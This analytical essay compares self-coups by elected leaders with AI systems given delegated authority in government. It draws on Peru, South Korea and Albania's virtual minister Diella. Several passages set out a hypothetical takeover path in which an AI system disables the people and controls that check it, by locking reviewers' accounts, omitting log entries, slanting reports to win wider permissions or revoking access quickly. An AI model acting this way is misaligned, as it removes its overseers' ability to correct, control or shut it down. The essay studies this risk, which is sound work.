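# Elected Incumbents and AI Systems with Delegated Authority: How Far the Self-Coup Comparison Holds

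## What is a self-coup, and what would its counterpart be for an AI system?

A self-coup (in Spanish, *autogolpe*) is an illegal move by a sitting chief executive to keep or expand power by disabling another branch of government, usually the legislature or the courts. The leader already holds office lawfully and uses that office to escape its limits. Some people fear a similar move from AI systems. Governments, armies and companies are giving these systems authority to act, and a system might use that authority to put itself beyond anyone's control. Few authors have worked out this comparison, so the AI half rests largely on inference.

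### The self-coup and its neighbours

Peru had a clear case of a self-coup in 1992. President Alberto Fujimori, whose party held only a handful of seats in congress, demanded that it approve decrees giving him extraordinary powers against terrorism. When congress resisted, he shut it down, and the army surrounded the building with tanks to keep lawmakers out. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) use Peru and eight other cases to identify what distinguishes a self-coup. On their account, a self-coup is organized and illegal, relies on coercion or the threat of it, targets a branch of government other than the executive and, above all, is started by the president or prime minister.

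That last trait separates a self-coup from a military coup, in which soldiers or other members of the state elite try to unseat the chief executive. On 11 September 1973, for example, Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. Soldiers may well take part in a self-coup too, but they act for the president.

An insurrection comes from civilians outside the government. The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is a borderline case. The people who broke in were outsiders, and the attack would have been an insurrection if they had acted on their own. Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify it as an attempted self-coup because, they argue, President Donald Trump instigated the crowd in order to stop Congress from certifying his defeat.

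Executive aggrandizement is the gradual weakening of checks on an elected executive, mostly by formally legal steps. The term comes from Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), whose main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum approved two dozen constitutional changes, after which the president could name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister direct power over the council that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. The government needed no military force and could cite a vote or a statute at each stage.

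These borders are less firm than the definitions suggest. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and lists another 90 incidents that nearly qualify. Pion-Berlin and colleagues, recoding a different data set that starts in 1949, find 31, most of them under dictatorships. Bermeo looks only at freely elected leaders who suspend the constitution outright, and finds that this happened in just one democracy, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Much of the gap comes from how illegal and how sudden each author requires a self-coup to be. Bermeo also argues that the sudden version had become rare in democracies while the slow, legal version was spreading. A comparison with AI that considered only the sudden version would therefore leave out the more common danger.

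Leaders still attempt sudden self-coups. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree within hours, as Kim (2026) recounts in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. He has appealed a life sentence imposed in February 2026, and on 4 December 2026 an appellate court set a further term of 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for the decree, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The life sentence was for the crime of insurrection, but in political science terms the event was a failed self-coup, since the order came from the presidency.

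### A chain of delegates

Delegated authority is power to decide or act that one party, the principal, grants to another, the delegate. The principal sets limits on that power and can in principle withdraw it. Modern government is a chain of such grants, and an AI system in a public office is the last delegate in the chain.

| Principal | Delegate | Terms of the grant | Ways to take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
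| Voters | President or prime minister | Constitution, term of office | The next election; between elections, impeachment or a no-confidence vote by legislators |
| President or prime minister | Ministers, officers, agency heads | Statutes, appointments, orders | Dismissal |
| Officials | AI system | Permissions, instructions, supply contract | Withdrawing permissions, switching the system off |

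A president and an AI system can both be seen as delegates, exercising power that neither owns. They differ in whom they answer to, on what terms, and how they can lose the post. Voters can dismiss a president directly, but they can remove an AI system only through intermediaries, who may want to keep it because they find it useful. In a company, the chain of delegation begins with shareholders and a board instead of voters, and in a monarchy it may begin with the ruler. The firm that trained the AI model also shaped its behaviour before any official gave it a task, which has no good parallel in a presidency.

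In this chain, Congress and the courts are, strictly speaking, fellow delegates of the public rather than the president's principals, and part of their job is to hold the president to the terms of the grant. A self-coup disables them so that nobody can enforce those terms. The equivalent for an AI system would be to use authority it already holds to disable the people and mechanisms that keep it within its limits, such as reviewers, auditors, security staff, access controls and the off switch. A breach of the terms on which the system received its authority would take the place of illegality. This definition is an inference from the political science, and the element of coercion carries over badly. Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat coercion as part of a self-coup, but an AI system might get the same result by locking a reviewer's account or leaving an entry out of a log.

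Executive aggrandizement also has a counterpart, but it must be defined more carefully. Suppose an agency widens an AI system's permissions ten times in two years, with proper approval each time. If officials do this because the system saves them work, they are delegating more authority, perhaps unwisely, but the system has not seized any. The parallel with Erdoğan holds only if the system itself steers those approvals, for example by slanting the reports officials use to make them. The two cases could look the same to outsiders for a long time.

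### What authority AI systems hold in late 2026

AI systems now draft documents, rank cases, approve claims, process purchases, and write and run code. How much of this work a person still checks varies considerably between offices.

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan, which is to move half of government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set the target in April 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the official release, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". By September, according to a later release with the same title, thirty-two AI advisors were assessing the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of matters before the Cabinet and presenting recommendations. The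 Cabinet also approved a system, supported by agentic AI, for issuing its decisions.

Much of this is still only planned. The strategy the Cabinet approved in November consists largely of targets, as Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap*: to train 80,000 federal employees, halve the time that government operations take, and keep at least 90 percent of the agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. The first four operational agents appeared in May. Earlier phases dealt with transactional work such as tax auditing and procurement, while the newer track extends to policy formulation under the motto "human leads, AI enables", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI*. That motto fits poorly with the April promise of autonomous decisions. Which of the two describes daily practice will depend on details such as who can overrule an agent and how often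 anyone does.

In the United States, a person usually still makes the final decision when AI is used. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, is piloting an agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases. Older machine-learning models flag unusual returns, which are compared with other data and sorted by risk. The agent then assembles the case for a human to decide. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) asks what the agency must keep on file so that a taxpayer can find out what the agent left out. The question also matters for the wider comparison, because an official who sees only the agent's file makes the final decision after the agent has already narrowed the choice.

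The same pattern appears elsewhere, with some strain. Department of Veterans Affairs officials insist that AI will not replace human claims processors, while a member of Congress relays staff complaints that the tools produce incorrect information, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that the patent office wants to give its examiners AI agents. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern that federal agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend as AI's part in rulemaking grows. The benefits firm WTW uses agents to pass employees' choices to 160 outside vendors, and people still sign off, according to *AI Agents Run WTW's Benefits Machine* (PYMNTS, 2026).

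Sign-off takes staff time, though, and some offices are giving it up. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reported in July that machines at the Kansas Department of Labor adjudicate routine claims automatically, while employees take the cases that call for judgment. In October Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and budget cuts, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). He proposed instead giving agents "minimal privileges", watching the networks continuously and having the agents report back. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep humans in the loop.

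AI systems hold positions, some with real discretion over money and entitlements, but the positions are narrow. None of these accounts describes a system with authority over its own permissions or over the people who could withdraw them. A president, by contrast, starts with command of the armed forces and often a role in choosing judges.

### The argument

The fear that AI systems might do what Fujimori did can be put as a short argument:

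1. Self-coups succeed through position more than through superior ability.
2. People are giving AI systems positions.
3. So AI systems might take power from inside without being overwhelmingly capable.

Many accounts of AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over people against their principals' wishes and for the systems' own ends, assume an AI far more capable than any human opponent. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes a "sudden loss of control" in which an AI rapidly reaches superintelligence and then carries out plans that people cannot stop. Chin compares this to the 1973 military coup in Chile. The self-coup argument instead concerns how far a moderately capable system could get if it already held the right position of authority. If such a system could take over, the danger could arrive earlier, and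 limits on what systems may do would matter as much as limits on how capable they are.

The claim about position is an interpretation of the political record, which supports it only in part. Fujimori closed congress by giving an order that the army carried out, not by outwitting its members. But Yoon also held the presidency and had armed men at the legislature's doors, and he lost within a day. Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out that presidents may have no means of coercion of their own and so need accomplices, the most important being the armed forces. The power of a position therefore depends on what other people will do for whoever holds it. The central question in the comparison is whether an AI system's position gives it any power of this kind, and counting how many offices have adopted AI does not answer it.

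The argument shows only that this might happen, not that it will. It assumes a system whose own aims conflict with its principals' aims, and gives no reason to expect one. It also implies that a system would need less ability, but the system would still need some, because even an insider has to recognize an opening, pick a moment and avoid early discovery.

The comparison also concerns AI systems that act for themselves. A president who used obedient AI systems to shut down a legislature would be carrying out a self-coup with new tools, and would hold the power afterwards. This is one form of what writers on AI call an AI-enabled coup. The same rule works here as the one Pion-Berlin and colleagues apply to 6 January, which is to consider who started the attempt, and for whose benefit, before considering who entered the building.

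### Which differences count

Presidents and AI systems differ in many ways, but a difference matters to the comparison only if it changes one of the steps by which a takeover works. The cases of Peru and South Korea suggest four steps: someone in office gives an order that exceeds the office's limits, other people or machines carry it out, those who could reverse it fail to do so in time, and the new arrangement lasts.

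Jorge Serrano of Guatemala attempted a self-coup while under investigation for corruption, a motive an AI system would not have. Motive affects how likely an attempt is, which is important, but it doesn't affect whether anyone obeys once an attempt has begun. Speed does matter at that stage, and it makes the AI case worse. South Korea's lawmakers were saved by having a few hours to reach their chamber and vote, but a system that could revoke every reviewer's access in seconds would leave no time to respond. Speed would matter much less in an office where a person had to carry out the system's orders by hand before they took effect.

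## What decides whether an elected leader's self-coup succeeds?

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that an elected leader's self-coup succeeds if the armed forces back it and fails if they don't. The cases mostly support this, but they don't settle why an army would back a self-coup or how much holding the presidency helps a leader win its support.

### The army in nine democracies

Pion-Berlin and colleagues count 31 self-coups in a list of 943 coups and self-coups between 1949 and 2019 compiled by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. Their breakdown by type of government covers 1951 to 2021 and adds up to 33, probably because it includes two attempts made after the Cline list ends. Self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships, 2 of 7 in presidential democracies, 2 of 2 in parliamentary democracies, and 3 of 3 in monarchies.

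Dictators often control the legislature already, so closing it proves little. The article therefore looks closely at nine attempts under at least minimally democratic governments, where the courts and the legislature had some independent power.

| Attempt | What the leader wanted | The army | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1958 | To avoid losing an election | Backed the leader | Assembly closed |
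| Uruguay, 1973 | To fight Marxist insurgents and stop corruption inquiries | Backed the leader | Congress closed |
| Peru, 1992 | To make security policy by decree | Backed the leader | Congress replaced by a compliant one |
| Guatemala, 1993 | To avoid impeachment | Refused | President resigned |
| Indonesia, 2001 | To avoid impeachment | Refused | President removed |
| Ecuador, 2005 | To dismiss the Supreme Court | Withdrew its support | President lost office |
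| The Gambia, 2016 | To overturn an election he had lost | Refused | President stepped down after West African states intervened |
| El Salvador, 2020 | To force congress to approve a loan | Backed the leader | President backed down after a court ruling |
| United States, 2021 | To overturn an election he had lost | Refused | Congress certified the result |

All three successful attempts had the army's support, and five of the six failed ones did not. If army support had no bearing on the outcome, a split this clear would occur by chance about one time in 21. That is decent evidence for such a small set, although the same researchers judged both what the army did and whether the attempt succeeded.

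"Success" here means that the leader overcame the other branch of government, even if he lost power soon afterward. Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, was ousted by his own army chief within three weeks of his self-coup, and Uruguay's generals pushed out Juan María Bordaberry in 1976. An army that can help a president override the legislature may soon decide that it doesn't need the president. The article counts four successes in democracies in its breakdown by type of government, but three in its case-by-case comparison.

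El Salvador is the exception to the rule about armies. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele entered the Legislative Assembly with 50 heavily armed soldiers and police because lawmakers had delayed a loan for his security plan. He threatened to provoke a popular insurrection and dissolve the assembly if they didn't approve the loan within a week. A few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count this as a failure on balance, although they define a failed attempt as one in which the president loses office, and Bukele kept his. The following year he no longer needed soldiers, because voters gave his party a large majority and the new assembly voted to dismiss the judges of the court's constitutional chamber.

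South Korea in 2024 may be a second exception. According to GIGA, a German research institute, loyal commanders backed President Yoon, but opposition parties and civil society defeated him through swift and unified resistance. Army support looks close to necessary for closing a working legislature by force, but it doesn't guarantee success.

### Why other counts are so much higher

In January 2021, the *Washington Post* reported an estimate of 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, 38 of them in democracies. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in *Asia Times* (2024), count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and report that more than four in five succeeded. Pion-Berlin and colleagues, by contrast, find that only two in seven succeeded in presidential democracies.

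Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If four in five such attempts succeeded, a random sample of seven would contain two or fewer successes only about once in 200 draws. The two teams count different things. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count cases of coercion, or the threat of it, against another branch of government. Chin and Wright count any concrete, observable and illegal step that a leader takes against others in the regime to gain power or stay longer. About 40 percent of their cases target elections or try to keep the winner out of office. Disqualifying a rival, for example, may require a compliant electoral commission but no military force. Only a quarter of their cases involve a declaration of emergency.

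Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, defines an autocoup as a leader staying in office beyond the original term by extra-constitutional means, and finds 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. The definition includes constitutional amendments that a legislature properly passed, so some of these leaders broke no law. It excludes leaders who gained power but did not extend their time in office. Fujimori's closure of congress therefore did not count as an autocoup until a new constitution allowed him to run again. Zhu drew 50 cases from the 279 that Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) assembled for *Incumbent takeovers* and excluded the other 229 because they involved gains in power without an extension of time in office.

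Part of the confusion comes from earlier research on coups. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Coup At the Capitol?* that most researchers have defined a coup as an attempt to unseat whoever holds executive power. That definition excludes attacks by a sitting leader. The word originally meant nearly the opposite, and in 1639 the French scholar Gabriel Naudé used it for bold acts that princes commit against the common law. Goldsmith, whose larger count draws on eight data sets, found no agreement even on where and when self-coups had happened.

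With only seven democratic cases, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent. The attempts are also a selected group, because presidents who expect their generals to refuse mostly won't try, and those who can get what they want by a vote have no reason to. We therefore can't infer a typical president's odds from these figures. But all five leaders whose armies refused failed.

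### How long the winners last

Success rates in Zhu's data vary widely by method. All ten leaders who set out to abolish their term limits succeeded, while all three who refused to accept an election result failed. Zhu argues that control over the courts, the legislature and the security forces matters more than how flagrantly a leader breaks the rules. That fits the figures, though three cases is a small sample, and a leader who has just lost an election has also shown weakness.

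Zhu then examines how long leaders stayed in power after a successful autocoup. Excluding anyone who lasted less than 180 days, they stayed another 9.4 years on average, compared with 6.6 years for leaders installed by a coup. The difference mostly disappears in a statistical model that accounts for regime type and for changes in the economy and in political violence. The model estimates a hazard ratio, which is the risk of forced removal at any given moment relative to the risk for a leader who took office normally. The ratio is 1.22 for autocoup leaders and 1.26 for leaders installed by a coup, and neither is statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no difference in risk.

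The type of regime made a much larger difference. Compared with leaders of dominant-party regimes, leaders of military regimes faced about 3.2 times the risk, and leaders of personalist regimes, in which power centres on one individual, faced about 1.8 times the risk. Only 20 autocoup leaders in the sample were forced out, so the model could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, the results show no sign that extending a term through an autocoup protects a leader, while having an organized ruling party seems to.

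### Peru, April 1992

The opposition-controlled congress had not blocked Fujimori completely. In his first two years it delegated lawmaking power to him fifteen times, and he used it to enact 158 laws. It did resist his austerity measures and the decrees he wanted against the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Pion-Berlin and colleagues judge that he could have built coalitions but chose not to.

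Fujimori also had reason to expect help. Army officers had been drafting plans to replace civilian government since the late 1980s. The Peruvian sociologist Fernando Rospigliosi argues that Fujimori and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, reached an understanding with some of these officers before Fujimori took office. If Rospigliosi is right, Fujimori had recruited his most important accomplices long before he ordered them to act.

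On the night of 5 April 1992, Fujimori announced on television that he was "temporarily dissolving" congress and "reorganizing" the judiciary. Decree Law 25418 gave the executive all legislative powers and suspended much of the constitution. Tanks moved to the congress building, and troops used tear gas on senators who tried to hold a session. Soldiers detained opposition politicians and journalists during the night. They occupied newspapers, radio stations and television stations for about forty hours and forbade editors to print the word "coup".

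The prime minister and the agriculture minister resigned, but the other ministers stayed. Most private business leaders supported the president, and the public apparently did too. In a poll by the firm APOYO, 71 percent approved of dissolving congress and 89 percent approved of restructuring the courts. The exact figures are not very reliable, because soldiers were supervising the press and the government allowed no other poll to be published. Still, historians generally accept that many Peruvians were tired of congress and the courts and welcomed the move.

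Members of Congress invoked the constitution, declared Fujimori removed and swore in the first vice president, Máximo San Román, who had been abroad on the night of the coup and had known nothing about it. But the army kept taking orders from Fujimori, no large public movement backed San Román, and he never governed. His legal claim was stronger than Fujimori's, but it had little effect without the army's support.

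Foreign pressure was brief. The United States suspended all aid except humanitarian assistance, then recognized Fujimori as Peru's legitimate leader two weeks after the coup. In November, officers led by General Jaime Salinas Sedó tried and failed to overthrow him. Elections that month, which some parties boycotted, gave Fujimori a majority in a new congress, which wrote the 1993 constitution. He won a second term in 1995 and a disputed third in 2000, but his government collapsed in scandal that year and he fled to Japan.

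### Why officers obey

A general explanation for why the army obeyed one president and ignored the other comes from *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, which relies heavily on interviews in Ghana. Singh argues that a coup is mostly a problem of coordination, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers dread fighting their own comrades and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to work out what the others will do and then does the same. Plotters win by making it look as if they have already won, so a broadcasting station can be more useful to them than a tank battalion.

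To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an officer would lose 10 points by ending up on the losing side and 2 points in conscience by obeying an unconstitutional order. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the president's chance of winning. The officer then loses 10(1 − *p*) + 2 points on average by obeying and 10*p* by refusing, so obeying is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.6. An army of such officers will obey if they all expect obedience and refuse if they all expect refusal, even though their opinion of the president is the same in both cases. Only an officer who would lose 10 points or more in conscience by obeying would refuse regardless of the odds.

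Singh's definition of a coup, which Powell and colleagues quote, covers only attempts to overthrow a government, so applying the theory to self-coups extends it. The extension is natural because a sitting president's order goes down the usual chain of command, where everyone expects everyone else to obey as before, while rebels have to create that expectation from nothing. This may be one reason why, by Chin and Wright's count, more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, compared with only about half of ordinary coups. Chin and Wright too say that success depends on coordinating many people, and they trace most failures to defections among military and party elites. Large protests can set off those defections by making soldiers doubt that the leader will win.

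Coordination also makes the finding about armies harder to interpret. If officers back whoever they expect to win, their support is partly a result of a self-coup's good prospects as well as a cause of its success. Guatemala's officers may have abandoned Jorge Serrano because they already expected him to fail.

Whether an army supports a self-coup depends on what it wants and what it thinks its duty is, as well as on expectations. Sharan Grewal, in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (2024), finds that powerful, politicized armies are the most likely to stage their own coups, while weaker and apolitical ones are more likely to help with a president's. Tunisia is the main example. Its armed forces had long been neglected, which made them easier to win over than an army used to having more. Before President Kais Saied froze parliament in July 2021, he gave them a ministry, the lead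 role in the response to covid-19 and unusually high promotions.

The Tunisian army's professional norms also helped Saied. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". Officers trained to stay out of politics took that to mean carrying out the president's order to shut parliament. The more politicized armies of Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil had fewer qualms about refusing. Training officers to obey civilians protects a country from military coups, but it can make a president's self-coup easier. Grewal proposes giving officers somewhere to send a doubtful order for legal review, so that refusing it need not look like a political act.

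### When presidents take the risk

Gretchen Helmke's *Institutions on the Edge* (2017), a study of clashes between branches of government in Latin America, starts earlier, with the president's decision to attempt a self-coup. As Pion-Berlin and colleagues summarize the argument, self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and the president can't reach a deal with the legislature, or wrongly believes that a deal is impossible. A president whose party is in the minority and can't find partners has the strongest incentive. The president weighs the possible gain against the risk of punishment, since courts can strike down the move and legislators can respond with impeachment or a vote of no confidence.

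The mistaken belief matters in Peru, where congress had already granted so much. The risk of punishment also deters a president less when he is about to lose office anyway, because he has little more to lose if the attempt fails. Serrano feared impeachment in Guatemala, and Abdurrahman Wahid of Indonesia was already facing it. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia and Donald Trump had lost elections. These four made all but one of the attempts that went ahead without the army. Desperation may therefore explain part of the low success rate in presidential democracies, since it pushes leaders into attempts that a more secure president would not make.

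Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that Helmke leaves out the armed forces. A court ruling or an impeachment vote punishes a president only if someone enforces it, and an army that sides with the president can prevent that. The gap is real, but the theory can be extended to fill it. A president who is sure of the generals has less punishment to fear and so needs less reason to attempt a self-coup. Officers will consider how cornered the president is when they judge who is going to win.

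### The steps of a self-coup

No single author sets out the steps of a self-coup, but these cases and theories together suggest five.

1. **A motive.** The leader wants something that bargaining and lawful means seem unable to deliver, such as a decree, another term or an escape from prosecution. Bukele's motive for using soldiers disappeared once he had the votes.

2. **An order that looks valid.** This is the one thing the office itself supplies. Fujimori's decree had a number and came from the lawful president. Such an order doesn't have to survive a judge's scrutiny later. It has to be plausible during the hours in which people are choosing whether to obey.

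3. **People who carry it out.** Someone has to drive the tanks, hold the doors of the legislature and take over the television stations. Serrano's attempt broke down here.

4. **Bystanders who comply.** Most ministers, officials, editors and citizens take no part in the attempt, but they can spoil it by resigning, publishing or going into the streets. Some stay quiet because they approve, including voters who forgive their own side, and others because they assume that the matter is already settled.

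5. **Survival of the attempt to remove the leader.** The other branches will usually try to take the office back, and the leader has to outlast them. Fujimori did. In Ecuador, congress voted to depose Lucio Gutiérrez, and when he refused to go, the army escorted him out of the palace. Pedro Castillo, who tried to repeat Fujimori's move in Peru in 2022, found that the army would not back him, and congress impeached him.

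## Does an AI system need a mandate or legal standing to take power?

Soldiers and officials acted on Fujimori's decree of April 1992 because it came from the president. An AI system has no mandate, which is the claim to rule that a leader gains by winning an election. It also has no legal standing, meaning the law doesn't recognize it as an office-holder with rights in the post and the power to give valid orders. Albania's prime minister announced a "virtual minister" in 2025, but the country's Constitutional Court has since found that the minister is a computer program and holds no office. An AI system therefore couldn't closely copy a self-coup. It could still have a large effect through orders that people issue in their own names, and the danger depends on how long that lasts and on what happens when somebody objects.

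### What election and office give an incumbent

About a century ago the German sociologist Max Weber defined domination as the likelihood that a particular group of people will obey a particular command. He named three grounds for accepting a command as legitimate: tradition, charisma (devotion to an exceptional person) and legality (belief in the rules that give someone the authority to issue orders). A president may have some charisma, but a tax clerk or a lieutenant obeys mostly because the rules give the president authority, and needn't admire the president to do so.

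Election and office help an incumbent carry out a self-coup in several ways. The right-hand column below lists the nearest equivalent an AI system in a government office might have to each, and these entries are inferences.

| What an incumbent has | How it helps in a self-coup | Nearest thing for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that people obey by default | Officials need a reason to refuse, rather than a reason to comply | Drafts and rankings that staff approve by routine |
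| Control of the treasury and appointments | The leader can pay supporters and replace opponents | Recommendations on spending and hiring, and sometimes permission to carry them out |
| A hearing in court | Removal takes time and must follow a procedure | None of its own, though its owner or supplier can sue |
| Foreign recognition | Access to aid, loans and assets abroad | None |
| A claim to speak for the people | Opponents appear to be defying the voters | None |

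Some of these advantages last even after an attempt fails. President Yoon of South Korea kept his title for four months after his martial law decree collapsed, because the Constitutional Court had to hear his case before it could remove him. Foreign recognition can also decide who controls a treasury. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts must treat Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president, because the British government had recognized him. As a result, Nicolás Maduro couldn't get at nearly $2 billion of Venezuelan gold in the Bank of England, even though he ran the country. But legal standing isn't enough to govern if the armed forces obey someone else. Guaidó never governed Venezuela, and Peru's lawful successor never governed Peru.

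Several people have tried to win a mandate for an AI system, and Kayser-Bril lists some of the attempts in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Andrew Gray, who stood for the British parliament in 2023 as an "AI-powered" candidate, received 99 votes out of about 36,000. Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, received 327 out of 11,500. *Experimenting with algorithmic governance* (Battista and Rivas-de-Roca, 2025) describes Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective and a technology foundation set up with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its leader. Even if Gray or Miller had won, a human would have held the office and could have stopped consulting the software at any time.

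### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's portal for public services. Within a few months it had handled nearly a million interactions and issued more than 36,000 documents, according to NDTV's *The Woman Fighting To Reclaim Her Face From Albania's 'AI Minister'*. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it alongside his new cabinet as the minister who would rid public tenders of corruption.

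The decrees that followed left Diella out of the cabinet. Article 100 of the Albanian constitution reserves cabinet seats for natural persons, which in law means human beings, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). On 15 September, President Bajram Begaj approved the cabinet's 16 members and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Three days later, Rama showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar declared, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

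Nobody has produced public evidence that Diella decides anything. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot". The government had released no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found much the same four months later. By then Diella had won an award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, the closest it has come to foreign recognition.

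Diella's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha. She says she agreed in December 2024 to let the e-Albania portal use them for a year, and that nobody told her about the ministerial role. In February 2026 an administrative court refused to suspend the use of her image while her case went ahead, and her lawyer said he would file the main suit, for one million euros, within days. Shehu reports that Bisha's filing named the Council of Ministers, the state IT agency AKSHI, a private company and Rama as defendants. It did not name Diella, since a program can't be a party to a lawsuit.

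In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court put senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August courts had ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, and prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two company owners but had not yet indicted anyone. The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

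The opposition challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, it argued that the government must not hand public tasks to a mechanism that can't take responsibility for its choices. The court rejected the challenge by a majority on 8 October 2026. In the court's announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the judges agreed with part of the opposition's case, writing that using a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. But they found no ground for reviewing the decrees. The disputed passages affected only Rama, so they were not general rules. The 39 legislators who brought the case were not themselves a party to any conflict between branches of government. And the court could not examine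 Diella's eligibility for office, because Diella was not an office-holder.

The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court said the rules on eligibility and incompatible functions don't apply to the virtual minister because it is a program with no legal capacity and no rights of its own. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organizational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the passages as unconstitutional.

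The ruling leaves the decrees in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). Under it, Diella has neither the advantages of office nor the checks that come with it. A human minister must meet eligibility conditions and give up incompatible posts, and the court can examine whether the minister has done so, but nobody can put Diella through that process. Soon after the announcement, Kayser-Bril had warned that officials who want to steer contracts to friends could tamper with a system that nobody can audit, then present the result as the machine's choice.

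In practice, Diella had little to do with procurement as of November 2026. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into the process by the autumn of 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. On 17 November, Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Under the plans in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will oversee drafting technical specifications, calculating price ceilings and evaluating bids, while people make the decisions. Rama also promised a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

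Battista and Rivas-de-Roca saw Diella as a shift toward the formal inclusion of AI in political decision-making. The court has since ruled out formal inclusion. But whatever its title, a system that helps write the specifications, sets the price ceiling and scores the bids may leave the human decision-maker little to decide.

### What the law makes of a machine's decision

The Albanian judges' view is close to one the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published in 2006. In its Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law on people who act for others, the institute wrote that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent (the legal term for a delegate). Programs are instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user faces the same legal consequences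 as with any other faulty tool. The institute included the words "at present", which leaves courts some room to change their minds.

Some US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also cover things other than AI, including plants and the weather in Utah's case. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. Such laws can keep an AI system out of a post, but they don't prevent the person in the post from signing whatever the system drafts.

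It is harder to say when a machine's output counts as an official decision. Judges disagreed about this in an Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In December 2014 the tax office sent Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. An official had typed some details into a computer template and had not read the letter it produced. Pintarich paid on time. The tax office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

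Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that an official decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their own mind and express it outwardly, and nobody had concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He pointed out that machines now make decisions that once needed human thought, and argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change accordingly. He also objected to letting officials disown a letter that everyone else would take for their decision.

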